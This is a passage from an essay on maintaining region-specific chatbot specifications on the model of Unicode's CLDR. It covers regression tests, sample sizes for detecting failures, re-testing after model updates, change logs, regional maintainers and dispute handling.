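
Each region therefore needs regression tests, a fixed set of requests that testers repeat after every change to check that what used to work still does. For the Argentine specification, these would include the three requests above. Testers should also run the same requests with Chile selected, and with no region selected, to catch changes that have spread beyond Argentina.

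The number of answers testers need depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a chatbot gives the right emergency number *n* times out of *n*, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a hundred correct answers, the failure rate could still be almost 3%, which is far too high for an ambulance number. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers with no failures. For advice, testers look for a change in how often answers include something. If the share of answers that mention paid care fell from 90% to 80%, testers would need about 200 answers from each version to have a good chance of noticing.

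Testers must also repeat all the tests when the developer updates the model, even if the specification hasn't changed. The biggest difference from CLDR is that a frozen specification can produce different behaviour with a new model, whereas a frozen version of CLDR's data will still give the same date format in ten years. A published version should therefore identify both the specification and the model, for example "specification 3.2 with the November model", and include the test results for that pair. Software makers can also stay on an old version of CLDR while they fix a problem, but chatbot users usually can't stay on an old model, so the tests have to be done before the developer retires it.

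Each entry in the change log should give the old value, the new value, the reason, the evidence and the person who approved it. CLDR's release notes also list known faults and give software makers notice of future changes. The Unicode Consortium announced its new week numbering for version 49 a year ahead, then postponed it. An AI developer could give schools and businesses similar notice before changing which country's law its model applies by default.

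The log should cover other organizations' changes too. Software makers that claim to conform to Unicode's standard must declare any CLDR values they replace. If an AI developer put the same condition in its contracts, a ministry that adapted the Argentine variant for schools would have to publish its changes.

Every region needs at least two named maintainers who live there, so that its entries don't depend on one person's taste or availability. Their names should normally be public. In countries where the government might punish someone for an entry about a border, an independent organization could hold the names instead. If a region loses its maintainers, its entries will slowly become wrong. The Unicode Consortium plans to remove locales from version 50 if they still lack core data. A developer could similarly give each regional entry an expiry date, after which the chatbot would return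 to the base and ask the user.

Each complaint should get a number, a date and a reply deadline in a public dispute queue. Maintainers can settle many complaints with evidence, as the South African contributors did with bank statements and photographs from shops. Evidence cannot settle a complaint about how the chatbot weighs family duty, or whether its account of the Falklands is fair. Such complaints should go to whichever body has the authority to decide, and the log should mark the entry as disputed until that body replies.

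A correction to an emergency number can't wait in that queue or for the next scheduled release. The Unicode Consortium issued three small releases between July and September 2026 just to keep up with changes to time zone data. The chatbot's table of emergency numbers needs an equally quick process, in which one maintainer makes the correction and another checks it the same day.
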